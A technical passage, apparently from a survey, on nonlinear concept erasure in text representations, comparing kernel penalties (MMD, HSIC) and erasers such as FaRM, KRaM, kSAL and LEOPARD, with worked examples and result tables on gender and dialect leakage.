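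For a binary task label Y, both targets can hold only if the labels are equally common in every group or Z carries no information about Y. Under conditional independence, the distribution of Z in each group is a mixture of the same two distributions, one for Y = 0 and one for Y = 1, weighted by how common each label is in that group. If those weights differ between groups, the mixtures can match only when the two distributions are identical, which means Z carries no information about Y.

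*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) bases the choice on an assumed causal structure. According to Saillenfest and Lemberger's summary, the method assumes that part of the input is free of the protected attribute, and it penalises differences between the conditional output distributions that the causal model makes relevant. A predictor that uses only the part of the text that S does not influence should have the same independence property as that part. That property depends on whether the label influences the text or the text determines the label.

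A person's profession shapes their biography, and men and women tend to hold different jobs, so even passages that gender does not influence correlate with gender. This correlation disappears within a profession. The conditional penalty is therefore appropriate, whereas a marginal penalty would also remove information about the job.

With product reviews, the text may instead determine the label, as when readers rate a review's sentiment. Suppose S and the rating correlate only through a common cause, such as the website that published the review. Then the part of the text that S does not influence is marginally independent of S, so the marginal penalty is appropriate. Conditioning on the rating would make the two dependent, since a high rating could come from either the text or the website. Marginal independence would also fail if the dataset's creators selected reviews by both S and the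 rating.

By this reasoning, marginal erasure of gender from biographies removes more than gender's own influence on the text. The recent text erasers still use the marginal penalty because it corresponds to full erasure and does not require Y. Saillenfest and Lemberger assume that the later task is unknown, which rules out the conditional penalty.

### Shrinking the representation

An eraser can lower either measure just by shrinking its output, as the −1, 0, +1 example showed. Adding a term to preserve information does not necessarily prevent this. If the term measures how well a decoder can rebuild X from Z, the decoder can learn to undo the shrinking, for example by multiplying Z by ten.

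Simai and colleagues close this loophole by scaling every vector to length 1 before computing HSIC. Obliviator, the eraser of Akbari and colleagues, also rewards HSIC between Z and the information worth keeping, so stretching Z could raise the reward without preserving anything more. Akbari and colleagues found that normalising each vector worked better than scaling each coordinate to unit variance. LEOPARD, the eraser of Saillenfest and Lemberger, is less able to shrink vectors because it uses an orthogonal projection, which preserves all lengths within the subspace it keeps.

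If the vectors are normalised before HSIC is computed, the penalty doesn't depend on their length. Suppose women's vectors had length 1 and men's had length 2, with the same distribution of directions. HSIC on the normalised vectors would be zero, but anyone with the original vectors could tell the groups apart by length. Whoever uses this penalty therefore has to release the normalised vectors or test the original ones with a probe.

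Making the bandwidth proportional to the typical distance between points also stops uniform shrinking, because the Gaussian kernel depends only on the ratio of distance to bandwidth. But neither remedy stops an encoder from shrinking only the directions that carry the concept. If those directions contribute little to the total length, normalisation barely changes them.

### Bandwidths that hide differences

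All kernel scores are close to 1 if the bandwidth is very large, and all scores between distinct points are close to 0 if it is very small. In both cases, MMD² and its gradient are nearly zero, however different the classes are. Researchers usually avoid these extremes by setting the bandwidth to the median or average distance between points in the sample.

In high dimensions, MMD² can be close to zero even when the bandwidth is sensible and the representation predicts the concept perfectly. Suppose a representation has 512 coordinates of independent standard normal noise and one more that is +1 for women and −1 for men, so a threshold at zero on the last coordinate predicts gender without error. With a bandwidth of 1, that coordinate alone gives an MMD² of 1.73. In the full representation, typical points lie about 32 apart, so the median rule sets the bandwidth near 32, and MMD² is only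 0.0024. If an encoder shrinks the gender coordinate to ±0.1, MMD² falls to 0.00002, but the same threshold still predicts gender without error.

A narrower bandwidth does not help here. With the bandwidth at a quarter of the typical distance, the average score between two points drops to 0.0004, and MMD² for the original ±1 coordinate is also about 0.00002. Logistic regression would easily find this signal, which is a plain difference in means. This may partly explain why the linear probe did better than the random forest in Louizos and colleagues' experiments.

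LEOPARD adds up five Gaussian kernels to cover several scales. Saillenfest and Lemberger set σ² to the mean squared distance between points in the batch, and use bandwidths of one eighth, one quarter, one half, one and two times σ. They tested fewer and more kernels on the biographies, applying LEACE first and then keeping 200 dimensions:

| Kernels | Gender accuracy (chance 53.5%) | Profession accuracy |
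|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.1% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 10 | 56.8% | 68.5% |

Saillenfest and Lemberger describe the results with one kernel as comparable in magnitude, but adding a second kernel removed more than half of the leakage above chance and lowered profession accuracy by two points. Further kernels had little additional effect. On the DIAL tweets, with 50 dimensions kept, going from one kernel to five only lowered race accuracy from 69.2% to 67.6%.

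Akbari and colleagues varied Obliviator's kernel bandwidth and found similar trade-off curves over a broad range. Narrow kernels erased more aggressively. The researchers attribute this to the flexibility of the witness functions, which can fit chance patterns in the sample and lead the eraser to remove information unrelated to the concept.

### Batches that are too small

Estimates from small batches can be biased, noisy or both. The estimate of MMD² that includes the similarity of each point to itself exceeds the true value, on average, by

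(1/m)(1 − E k(a, a′)) + (1/n)(1 − E k(b, b′)),

where m and n are the numbers of points from the two classes. For the 513-coordinate example, a batch with 50 women and 50 men gives an excess of 0.016, more than six times the 0.0024 that comes from gender. With 4,096 of each, it is 0.0002.

This excess also distorts training because it shrinks as members of the same class move closer together. Minimising the estimate therefore rewards an encoder for collapsing its output, even if the classes already match. Louizos and colleagues used this estimator with batches of 100.

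LEOPARD uses the unbiased estimator, which leaves only the noise. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested three batch sizes on the biographies, again after LEACE:

| Batch size | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 200 | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 2,048 | 200 | 61.4% | 70.1% |
| 512 | 200 | 65.3% | 70.7% |
| 8,192 | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| 2,048 | 50 | 54.9% | 58.3% |
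| 512 | 50 | 58.2% | 62.2% |

When the number of dimensions kept is fixed, smaller batches leave more information about both gender and profession, so it is fairer to compare settings that leave similar amounts of gender information. A batch of 8,192 with 200 dimensions leaves slightly less gender information than a batch of 512 with 50 dimensions, and its profession accuracy is six points higher. Batch size made almost no difference on DIAL, where race accuracy with 50 dimensions kept was between 67.6% and 68.6% for all three sizes.

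A conditional penalty would need even larger batches, because it compares the groups within each task label. If a profession accounts for 1% of the biographies and a tenth of those describe men, a batch of 8,192 contains only about eight biographies of men in that profession.

### Exact kernels or random features

Large batches are difficult because time and memory grow with the number of pairs, and so with the square of the batch size. The training split in Saillenfest and Lemberger has about 260,000 biographies, and a matrix of all their pairwise scores would take up about 270 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

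Random Fourier features avoid the pairwise scores. They rely on the identity

k(z, z′) = E[2 cos(wᵀz + b) cos(wᵀz′ + b)]

for the Gaussian kernel, where the entries of w are normal with standard deviation 1/σ and b is uniform between 0 and 2π. Drawing D pairs (w, b) turns each vector into D numbers, √(2/D) · cos(wᵀz + b), whose inner products approximate the kernel. For two points one bandwidth apart, whose exact score is 0.61, the typical error is 0.04 with 500 features and 0.007 with 16,384.

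MMD² is then the squared distance between two average feature vectors, and HSIC is the sum of squared covariances between the features and the one-hot labels. For a fixed D, the cost grows only in proportion to the number of vectors. Louizos and colleagues already used 500 such features in 2015. The recent erasers make different choices:

| Eraser | Penalty | Bandwidth | Kernel computation | Batch size |
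|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, by Saillenfest and Lemberger | MMD², unbiased | five multiples of the average distance | exact | 8,192 for biographies, 10,777 (all training words) for GloVe, 2,048 for DIAL |
| Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues | HSIC | median distance | 2,500 or 6,000 random features at first, then 1,500 | whole training set |
| Conditional autoencoder, by Simai and colleagues | HSIC | median distance in each batch, at least 0.05 | 16,384 random features | 16,384 |

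The minimum of 0.05 prevents the kernel from becoming degenerate when the vectors bunch together and their median distance is near zero. It doesn't affect vectors that are well spread out, because two unit vectors in random directions are about 1.4 apart in many dimensions.

Random features weaken the guarantee that a value of zero means independence. A finite set of D cosines does not give a characteristic kernel, because two different distributions can have the same D averages. An encoder trained against one fixed draw of features could in principle match those averages while the distributions still differ. Drawing new features during training makes this harder, and computing the exact HSIC on held-out data tests whether it has happened.

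Akbari and colleagues report that random features on the whole training set consistently did better than exact kernels on smaller batches. That comparison changes both the kernel computation and the batch size. Simai and colleagues separated the two by training with exact kernels and with random features at batch sizes of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 on Bias in Bios and both DIAL tasks, with everything else the same. They scored each run by utility minus leakage. At equal batch sizes, the two approaches' scores never differed by more than 1.9 points, and neither approach did consistently better. The exact HSIC on held-out data was also indistinguishable between them, so there was no sign that the encoder had kept dependence that the random features failed to detect.

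At a batch size of 16,384, exact kernels took eight times as long as random features and needed about 9.3 gibibytes of memory. A single kernel matrix at that size has 270 million entries and occupies about one gibibyte, and centring and gradient computation require further copies. With the batch halved to 8,192, exact kernels were still four times slower per epoch than random features at 16,384, and the scores of these two settings differed by 3.2 points on the biographies and 2.8 on DIAL-Mention. The advantage that Akbari and colleagues saw for random features therefore probably came from the larger batches they make practical, not from the approximation itself.

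## Why do earlier nonlinear erasers stop short of independence?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers proposed several erasers against nonlinear probes that do not compare whole distributions. Some equalise the classes' covariances as well as their means, some apply linear erasure to kernel features, and others spread out the vectors within each class. Each controls only certain statistics of the erased vectors, so two classes can match on those statistics and still have different distributions.

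### Matching means and covariances

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derived an affine map that gives two classes the same mean and covariance. They developed it for steering, which pushes a model's vectors from one class towards another, for example from toxic text towards harmless text. The same map can hide a concept, because it makes one class resemble the other. It leaves class B alone and turns each vector X from class A into

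Z = W(X − m_A) + m_B,

where m_A and m_B are the class means. The matrix W depends on the class covariances V_A and V_B:

W = V_A^(−1/2) (V_A^(1/2) V_B V_A^(1/2))^(1/2) V_A^(−1/2).

With a single coordinate, W is class B's standard deviation divided by class A's. If class A has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and class B has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, a value of 4 in class A becomes 3 + 4/2 = 5. The original value is two standard deviations above class A's mean, and the new value is two above class B's. Among all affine maps that give class A the mean and covariance of class B, this map moves the vectors least in mean squared distance.

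If both classes are normally distributed, the map erases the concept completely, because a mean and a covariance determine a normal distribution. *MidSteer* (2026), a later paper on steering, accordingly describes the method as aligning distributions under Gaussian assumptions. For other data, the map can leave the concept easy to detect. In the earlier example, both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, with class A at −1 and +1 and class B at −2, 0 and +2. W is therefore 1, and the map changes nothing. The classes share no points, and a small neural network can separate them perfectly.

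Singh and colleagues also prove that, after the map, the average squared distance between two vectors from the same class equals that between two vectors from different classes. The example satisfies this, since both averages are 2. But the nearest neighbours of any point in class A are other members of class A at the same position. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that local neighbourhoods may still reveal the concept.

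On real biographies, the map mixed the genders within neighbourhoods better than the theorem guarantees. About 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, the share expected by chance. The map also reduced bias in a logistic regression that predicted professions from BERT vectors. Singh and colleagues measured this bias with the true-positive gap, which is the difference between the percentages of men and women in a profession whom the classifier identifies correctly, combined across professions as a root mean square. The gap fell from 0.155 to 0.093, compared with 0.137 after LEACE, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.9% to 78.5%. Shifting the means alone left a gap of 0.141, so most of the improvement came from matching the covariances.

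The method also requires the class of every vector it processes, including new ones. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues predicted gender with a small neural network that was 96.8% accurate. The other erasers in this section need concept labels only for training.

### Linear erasure on kernel features

Since a kernel turns nonlinear patterns in X into linear ones in its features φ(X), it seems natural to apply a linear eraser to the features. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game between a projection P, which deletes one direction of the feature space, and a linear predictor θ, which tries to recover the concept from the rest:

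max over P, min over θ: Σ_i loss(s_i, ⟨θ, Pφ(x_i)⟩).

Evaluating this objective once with exact kernel scores takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of training vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore used the Nyström method, which derives a short approximate feature vector (1,024 numbers in their case) from part of the kernel matrix.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) describes a similar eraser that doesn't require a game. Its linear method, SAL (spectral attribute removal), computes the cross-covariance matrix between the representation and the labels and deletes the directions with the largest singular values. Belrose and colleagues showed that deleting every direction with a nonzero singular value guarantees linear guardedness. The kernel version, kSAL, applies SAL to φ(X) using only kernel scores.

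Both methods aim for the same condition, that the projected features have equal means in every class:

E(Pφ(X) | S = s) = E(Pφ(X)) for every value s.

This resembles the condition for independence under a characteristic kernel, but that condition applies to the full features φ(X). The projection has removed the direction in which the class means differed, so the mean of the projected features no longer determines the distribution. Equal means after projection therefore guarantee only linear guardedness in feature space.

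In the original example, class A is at −1 and +1 and class B is at 0. The quadratic kernel's features, (1, √2·x, x²), have class means of (1, 0, 1) for A and (1, 0, 0) for B. The means differ only in the third feature, so the eraser deletes it. The second feature is still −√2 and +√2 for class A and 0 for class B. This is the original dataset multiplied by √2, so squaring the feature separates the classes again.

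The problem remains with a Gaussian kernel, even though that kernel is characteristic. The eraser deletes the direction from φ(0) to the midpoint of φ(−1) and φ(+1), so the projected point for class B coincides with the midpoint of the two projected points for class A. At bandwidth 1, the three projected points lie on a line at −0.66, 0 and +0.66. Removing two directions with kSAL deletes both class means when the label is two-class and one-hot, but it leaves the same arrangement.

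Akbari and colleagues argue that a linear eraser in feature space remains vulnerable to any adversary that uses nonlinear patterns in that space. They add that such an eraser would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately normal. For a discrete concept, the classes would also need equal covariances.

Most users need a vector of the original kind, not a list of projected kernel features. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to turn each x into a vector z whose features φ(z) are close to Pφ(x) and have almost no component in the deleted direction. If the network could do this exactly, the complete features of Z would have the same mean in every class. For a characteristic kernel, this means that Z is independent of the concept, which is a stronger result than the projection achieves.

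However, an exact solution usually does not exist. Every feature vector of a Gaussian kernel has length 1, because k(z, z) = 1, but the projection shortens any feature vector with a component in the deleted direction. The network can therefore only produce an approximation, and a small remaining difference between mean features can be enough for a probe to detect the concept, as the 513-coordinate example showed.

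Ravfogel and colleagues tested how well erasure protects against different probes, using GloVe embeddings of words with a male or female bias. Chance accuracy is about 50%, and before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted the bias with over 99% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy after erasure for each combination of erasure kernel and probe. In the columns for particular kernels, a probe from the same kernel family as the eraser uses different settings from the eraser, except for the linear kernel.

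| Erasing kernel | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial probe | Gaussian probe | Laplace probe | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 61% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 65% | 97% |

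Erasing with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel only partly protected against probes that used the same kernel. Protection against the eraser's own kernel hardly extended to other nonlinear probes. Changing the polynomial kernel's settings was enough to raise probe accuracy from 59% to 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% in every case. Results for the linear and Gaussian kernels were almost identical, so the Gaussian kernel added practically nothing to linear erasure against these probes. Learned and uniform mixtures of the kernels did no better.

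The experiment tested the hypothesis that a single kernel captures all the gender information, and Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the results contradict it. They argue that a different kernel, or the same kernel with different settings, defines different features. Removing the features that reveal gender to one classifier need not affect those that another uses.

The erased vectors kept most of their other information. The correlation between word similarities and human ratings fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396, and the accuracy of predicting professions from BERT biographies fell from 76.9% to 74.2% with a Gaussian kernel. These small losses are less impressive because a neural network can still recover the gender of almost every word.

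Shao and colleagues report much lower leakage for kSAL. After they removed two directions, accuracy on the gendered GloVe words fell from 99.9% to 44.5% with a quadratic kernel and from 95.7% to 50.2% with a Gaussian one. But each classifier used the same kernel as the eraser, so the test checked only the condition that the method enforces. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that such methods protect against a specific class of classifiers and that more complex correlations could survive.

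Limited computing power also restricted kSAL's training to 15,000 biographies, which took about five hours on one processor. With the quadratic kernel, the gap in true-positive rate between men and women fell from 0.33 to 0.25, and profession accuracy stayed at 77%. With the Gaussian kernel, the gap rose from 0.23 to 0.31 while accuracy rose from 61% to 68%. The paper calls this result unexpected, and it may reflect the overfitting observed in the experiments.

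### Spreading out each class

Rate-distortion erasers start from a different observation. A probe can often predict a concept because vectors with the same concept value cluster together, so an eraser could break up the clusters. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, do this with FaRM (fairness-aware rate maximization). It measures how spread out a set of vectors is by its coding rate,

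R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²) M),

where d is the number of coordinates and M is the second-moment matrix, the average of zzᵀ over the set. For normally distributed vectors with mean zero, this is the number of bits per vector needed to record them with precision ε.

The determinant multiplies one factor for each eigenvalue of M, so the rate is high when the vectors vary in many uncorrelated directions. With d = 2 and ε = 1, unit vectors that all point the same way have a rate of 0.79 bits. If they are spread evenly over both directions, the rate is 1 bit, the maximum for unit vectors. FaRM gives all vectors the same length because otherwise the network could raise the rate by making them longer.

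The unsupervised version trains a neural network to maximise

Σ_s p_s R(Z_s) + R(Z),

where Z_s is the set of erased vectors with concept value s, and p_s is its share of the data. The sum spreads out each class, and the last term preserves variety in the dataset as a whole. The supervised version retrains BERT together with a task classifier and adds a weighted multiple of Σ_s p_s R(Z_s) − R(Z) to the task objective. Subtracting R(Z) keeps the dataset compact, so that the classes have to overlap as they spread. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found that without a task loss, this second objective made the representations collapse.

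The formulas show that FaRM equalises the second-moment matrices of the classes. The logarithm of a determinant is a concave function of the matrix, so the weighted average of the class rates cannot exceed R(Z), and it equals R(Z) exactly when every class has the same second-moment matrix. The unsupervised objective is also highest when the classes share a second-moment matrix, in this case one with equal variation in every direction.

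Having equal second-moment matrices is a weaker condition than having equal means and covariances. The mean m enters the matrix only through mmᵀ, which stays the same if m changes sign. Suppose class A consists of the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and class B of (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each class has a rate of 1 bit, and so does the whole dataset, so FaRM's erasure terms are at their maximum. But the two coordinates sum to +1 in class A and −1 in class B, so a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly. FaRM's objective therefore does not guarantee even linear guardedness.

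In the first experiments, training did not end in such a configuration. After FaRM, a neural network could predict the gender association of GloVe words with only 53.9% accuracy, down from 100%. For BERT biographies, gender accuracy fell from 99.6% to 55.6%, against a chance level of 53.9%, but profession accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 55.8%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi attribute the loss in profession accuracy to the correlation between gender and profession. They also found that a shallower network or shorter training kept profession accuracy high but left much more gender information in the representations.

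Leakage also depended on how the data were sampled. On tweets with equal shares of both dialects in each sentiment, a probe recovered the "race" label with 54.2% accuracy. When African-American English made up 60% of the happy tweets and 40% of the sad ones, accuracy rose to 69.9%. With shares of 80% and 20%, accuracy was only 52.1%, so a stronger correlation between dialect and sentiment did not consistently mean more leakage. The supervised version left almost no race information in tweets. On biographies, however, the probe's F1 score for gender (a combination of precision and recall) was still 7.4 points above the majority baseline.

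### A kernel over concept labels

FaRM has to divide the data into classes, which is impossible for a continuous concept without binning it. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, removed this restriction with KRaM. They replaced the separate class rates with a single one:

R(Z | K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) (ZZᵀ ⊙ K)).

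Here Z is the matrix whose n rows are the erased vectors, so ZZᵀ contains the inner products of all pairs. K contains the similarities between their concept labels, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Maximising this rate pushes two vectors apart more strongly the more similar their labels are. For a categorical concept, K is 1 for pairs with the same label and 0 otherwise, and the formula becomes a sum of one term per class, much as in FaRM. For a continuous concept, K comes from a Gaussian kernel on the labels, so two towns with population shares of 30% and 31% count as nearly the same class. KRaM compares representations only through their inner products, whereas MMD and HSIC compare them with a kernel.

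Spreading out similar pairs can also inflate the whole dataset, and the classes may then stay apart as they grow. KRaM therefore maximises

R(Z | K) − λ|R(Z) − b|,

where b is the coding rate of the original vectors. The penalty limits both inflation and collapse. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues raised the target above b, gender accuracy rose, which supports their reason for the constraint. A larger λ also weakened erasure, because training then concentrated on the total rate.

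The constraint allows the four-point example. If those points are the original vectors, leaving them unchanged keeps R(Z) at b and puts R(Z | K) at its maximum, 1.17 bits for d = 2 and ε = 1. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* expresses KRaM's erasure criterion as the gap between R(Z | K) and this upper bound. In the example the gap is zero, yet a linear classifier makes no errors. The criterion rewards dissimilarity between vectors with similar labels, which is a different goal from giving the classes the same distribution.

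Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared the categorical erasers using the same type of neural probe. For each word, the neighbour overlap in the table is the share of the nearest half of the dataset that is still in the nearest half after erasure. Random vectors give an overlap of 0.50.

| Vectors | Race accuracy, tweets | Sentiment accuracy, tweets | Gender accuracy, GloVe words | Neighbour overlap, GloVe words |
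|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.7% | 75.5% | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| Kernelized Concept Erasure | 80.1% | 75.0% | 63.5% | 0.62 |
| FaRM | 54.2% | 74.8% | 53.9% | 0.65 |
| KRaM with a linear eraser | 67.5% | 75.4% | 67.0% | 0.73 |
| KRaM | 54.0% | 72.4% | 52.6% | 0.65 |
| Random | 50.5% | 50.8% | 50.2% | 0.50 |

On the tweets, FaRM and KRaM left far less race information than Kernelized Concept Erasure and lowered sentiment accuracy by at most three points. On the words, all three nonlinear methods heavily disrupted the neighbourhoods. The 63.5% for Kernelized Concept Erasure is well below the 97% in its own paper. In this comparison, erasure reduced the rank of the word representations from 300 to 100, so the two experiments probably used different outputs of the method.

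KRaM's results on continuous concepts are harder to interpret. In a synthetic test, the concept was a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of about 0.083. After KRaM, the probe's error was 0.109, worse than this constant guess. But after INLP with binned labels, the error was 0.084, which is also no better than the guess. INLP is an older method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects away the direction it uses. It preserved more of the neighbourhoods than KRaM, with an overlap of 0.85 against 0.67.

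KRaM's advantage was clearer on data about 1,994 US communities, where the concept was the share of African-American residents. The probe's error rose from 0.030 to 0.104 with KRaM, compared with 0.064 for FaRM on binned labels. The error on the task, predicting violent crime, rose from 0.046 to 0.069. KRaM can also erase several scores at once. On online comments scored for six religious categories, it raised the probe's error for most categories more than the other methods did, while accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%.

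Another objection, from Saillenfest and Lemberger, is that FaRM and KRaM try to perform an irreversible operation with networks that learn invertible functions to produce Z, and that training makes these functions only nearly non-invertible. If the learned function is still invertible, a stronger probe may be able to undo it.

One of KRaM's own tests illustrates the concern. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues generated points in two dimensions and erased the vertical coordinate. The two main directions of variation held 65% and 35% of the total variance before erasure, and 99.998% and 0.002% afterwards. The paper presents this as a successful deletion, but the smaller direction still has a standard deviation about 1/220 of the larger one's. If the smaller direction still carries the concept, an adversary can recover it by rescaling.

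In later tests, Saillenfest and Lemberger confirmed low leakage for FaRM and KRaM on words and tweets, but both methods again lost much of the profession information on biographies. However, Akbari and colleagues trained several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy among them. Even after the best earlier eraser, this accuracy was 8 to 14 points above chance.

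## How does LEOPARD match class-conditional distributions with a projection?

LEOPARD, the eraser of Saillenfest and Lemberger, minimises MMD between the classes to make their class-conditional distributions equal, not just their means or covariances. It is an orthogonal projection that keeps r directions of the representation space, chosen during training, and deletes the others.

Suppose the vectors in the earlier example, with class A at −1 and +1 and class B at 0, also have a second coordinate that is unrelated to the first and has the same distribution in both classes. LEACE leaves these vectors unchanged because the class means are already equal. LEOPARD with r = 1 can delete the first coordinate and keep the second, which makes Z independent of S.

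### Learning the projection

The eraser computes Z = PX, with P = UUᵀ. The matrix U has d rows, one for each coordinate of X, and r columns. If the columns are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1), UᵀX gives the coordinates of X along the r kept directions. Multiplying by U turns these back into a vector of d numbers.

Training minimises

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + Σ_{s<t} MMD²(Z_s, Z_t),

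where Z_s stands for the erased vectors of class s, and the norm in the first term is the sum of the squared entries. This term is the orthogonality loss, which is zero exactly when the columns of U are orthonormal. The second term adds up the squared MMD of every pair of classes. There is one pair for binary gender and three for the GloVe word groups.

U initially selects the first r coordinates of X. Each training step erases the concept from a batch of vectors, estimates the loss with the mixture of five kernels described earlier, and adjusts U by gradient descent. Saillenfest and Lemberger repeat this for 100 passes over the biographies.

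The columns of U are then only approximately orthonormal, so a final step rounds UUᵀ to the nearest exact projection. It keeps the r eigenvectors of UUᵀ with the largest eigenvalues and sets those eigenvalues to 1. If λ₁, …, λ_r are the eigenvalues before rounding, the squared distance between the old matrix and the new one is Σ(λ_i − 1)². This equals the orthogonality loss, so rounding changes the matrix little if that loss is small at the end of training.

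Rounding the eigenvalues can bring back some of the concept, even if it changes the matrix only slightly. An eigenvalue below 1 shrinks the vectors along one direction, which lowers MMD if that direction carries gender information. Rounding it up to 1 undoes the shrinkage. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that the unrounded matrix may erase better. Since the algorithm outputs the rounded projection, probes trained on the projected vectors can use any signal that rounding restores.

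LEOPARD learns d·r parameters, which is 115,200 for 768-dimensional BERT vectors with r = 150. A single neural-network layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, and the versions of FaRM and KRaM in the same paper have four to seven layers.

The loss has no term for keeping useful information. The orthogonality loss and the fixed rank ensure that the projection keeps r directions, but not that those directions are informative. If the classes match equally well in two subspaces, one rich in information about professions and the other mostly noise, the loss is the same for both.

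An older method, from *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021), does include such a reward. It also looks for an orthogonal projection under which two groups have the same distribution. Among the projections that bring MMD to zero, or within a small tolerance, it looks for the one that retains the most variance, as ordinary principal component analysis does. The algorithm also keeps the columns exactly orthonormal throughout training, so it needs no rounding. Favoring high variance rules out directions in which the vectors hardly differ, though it does not guarantee that the chosen directions are useful for a later task.

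The sum over pairs of classes requires a discrete concept, so LEOPARD, like FaRM, can handle a continuous one only after binning. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest handling several discrete concepts by adding one erasure loss for each. This would make Z independent of each concept on its own, but Z could still depend on their combinations. For example, a coordinate that indicates whether a person is either a woman over 40 or a man under 40 can be independent of gender and of age, yet combining it with the person's gender gives their age group.

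### Why apply LEACE first?

Saillenfest and Lemberger found that LEOPARD worked better after they had removed the linear signal from the vectors. Their cascaded version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE, which deletes one direction for binary gender and two for the three word groups. LEOPARD then learns a projection within the remaining 767 or 298 dimensions. The two steps together are still an orthogonal projection of rank r.

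The representations remain linearly guarded after the second step, because equal class means stay equal under any linear map. Belrose and colleagues showed that the orthogonal form of LEACE preserves less of the variance than standard LEACE, which is generally not an orthogonal projection.

The first step is useful because training ends at a small positive MMD, and in high dimensions the MMD can be small even when the means are far apart, as in the 513-coordinate example. If the MMD reached zero, the first step would be unnecessary, because with a Gaussian kernel zero MMD means that the distributions are equal, and so their means are too.

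Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, calculated how MMD depends on the number of dimensions. They took two normal distributions with variance v in every coordinate and means a distance Δ apart. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ,

MMD² ≈ Δ² / (σ²(1 + 2v/σ²)^(d/2 + 1)).

The typical distance between points grows with √d. If the bandwidth grows with this distance, MMD² falls roughly in proportion to 1/d, even though the gap between the means stays the same. A linear classifier uses only the direction in which the means differ, so the extra dimensions do not affect its best possible accuracy.

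Suppose the means are two standard deviations apart and σ² is the mean squared distance between points, as in one of LEOPARD's five kernels. MMD² is then about 0.1 in 10 dimensions, 0.008 in 150 and 0.0016 in 768. In all three cases, the best linear classifier is right 84% of the time.

A few extreme points can also make the means differ while MMD stays small. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) proves that MMD can go to zero while the moments stay different if the kernel's functions do not grow far from the origin, which is true of a Gaussian kernel because its functions are bounded. With such a kernel, moving one point in every thousand by a thousand units shifts the mean by one unit but changes MMD by at most 0.0014. Such rare points would hardly improve a probe's accuracy, so the effect of dimension more likely explains LEOPARD's results.

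### Results on biographies

Saillenfest and Lemberger compared both versions of LEOPARD with their own implementations of FaRM and KRaM. The table shows the accuracy of small neural networks on BERT vectors of biographies.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy (chance 53.5%) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, r = 150 | 82.1% | 75.5% |
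| LEOPARD, r = 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, r = 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, r = 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, r = 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

At r = 150, applying LEACE first lowered gender accuracy by 26 points but also lowered profession accuracy by 10. A fairer comparison uses settings with similar leakage. The standard version had to be reduced to 10 dimensions to bring gender accuracy below 60%, while the cascaded version did so with 250 dimensions and kept nearly 17 points more profession accuracy.

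Applying LEACE first did not help FaRM or KRaM, whose accuracies on the biographies changed by at most one point. This supports the explanation that standard LEOPARD has particular difficulty with gaps between means, although the evidence is indirect because the probes were nonlinear.

With r = 150, cascaded LEOPARD left slightly less gender information than KRaM, and its profession accuracy was 14 points higher. Even compared with the better figures from FaRM's original paper, it had about the same leakage and almost ten points higher profession accuracy.

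The comparison still favours LEOPARD in one way. It shows LEOPARD at many ranks, so a reader can pick the best trade-off, but shows FaRM and KRaM at only one setting each. These two methods also have settings that trade leakage against utility, such as the depth of FaRM's network.

### Results on words and tweets

For the GloVe words, Saillenfest and Lemberger measured utility by the same neighbour overlap as in the KRaM comparison, and by the correlation between word similarities and human ratings for 196 word pairs.

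| Eraser | Accuracy, male- or female-biased (chance 50%) | Accuracy, all three groups (chance 33.3%) | Neighbour overlap (random 0.50) | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 36.4% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 36.1% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, r = 75 | 57.3% | 39.7% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
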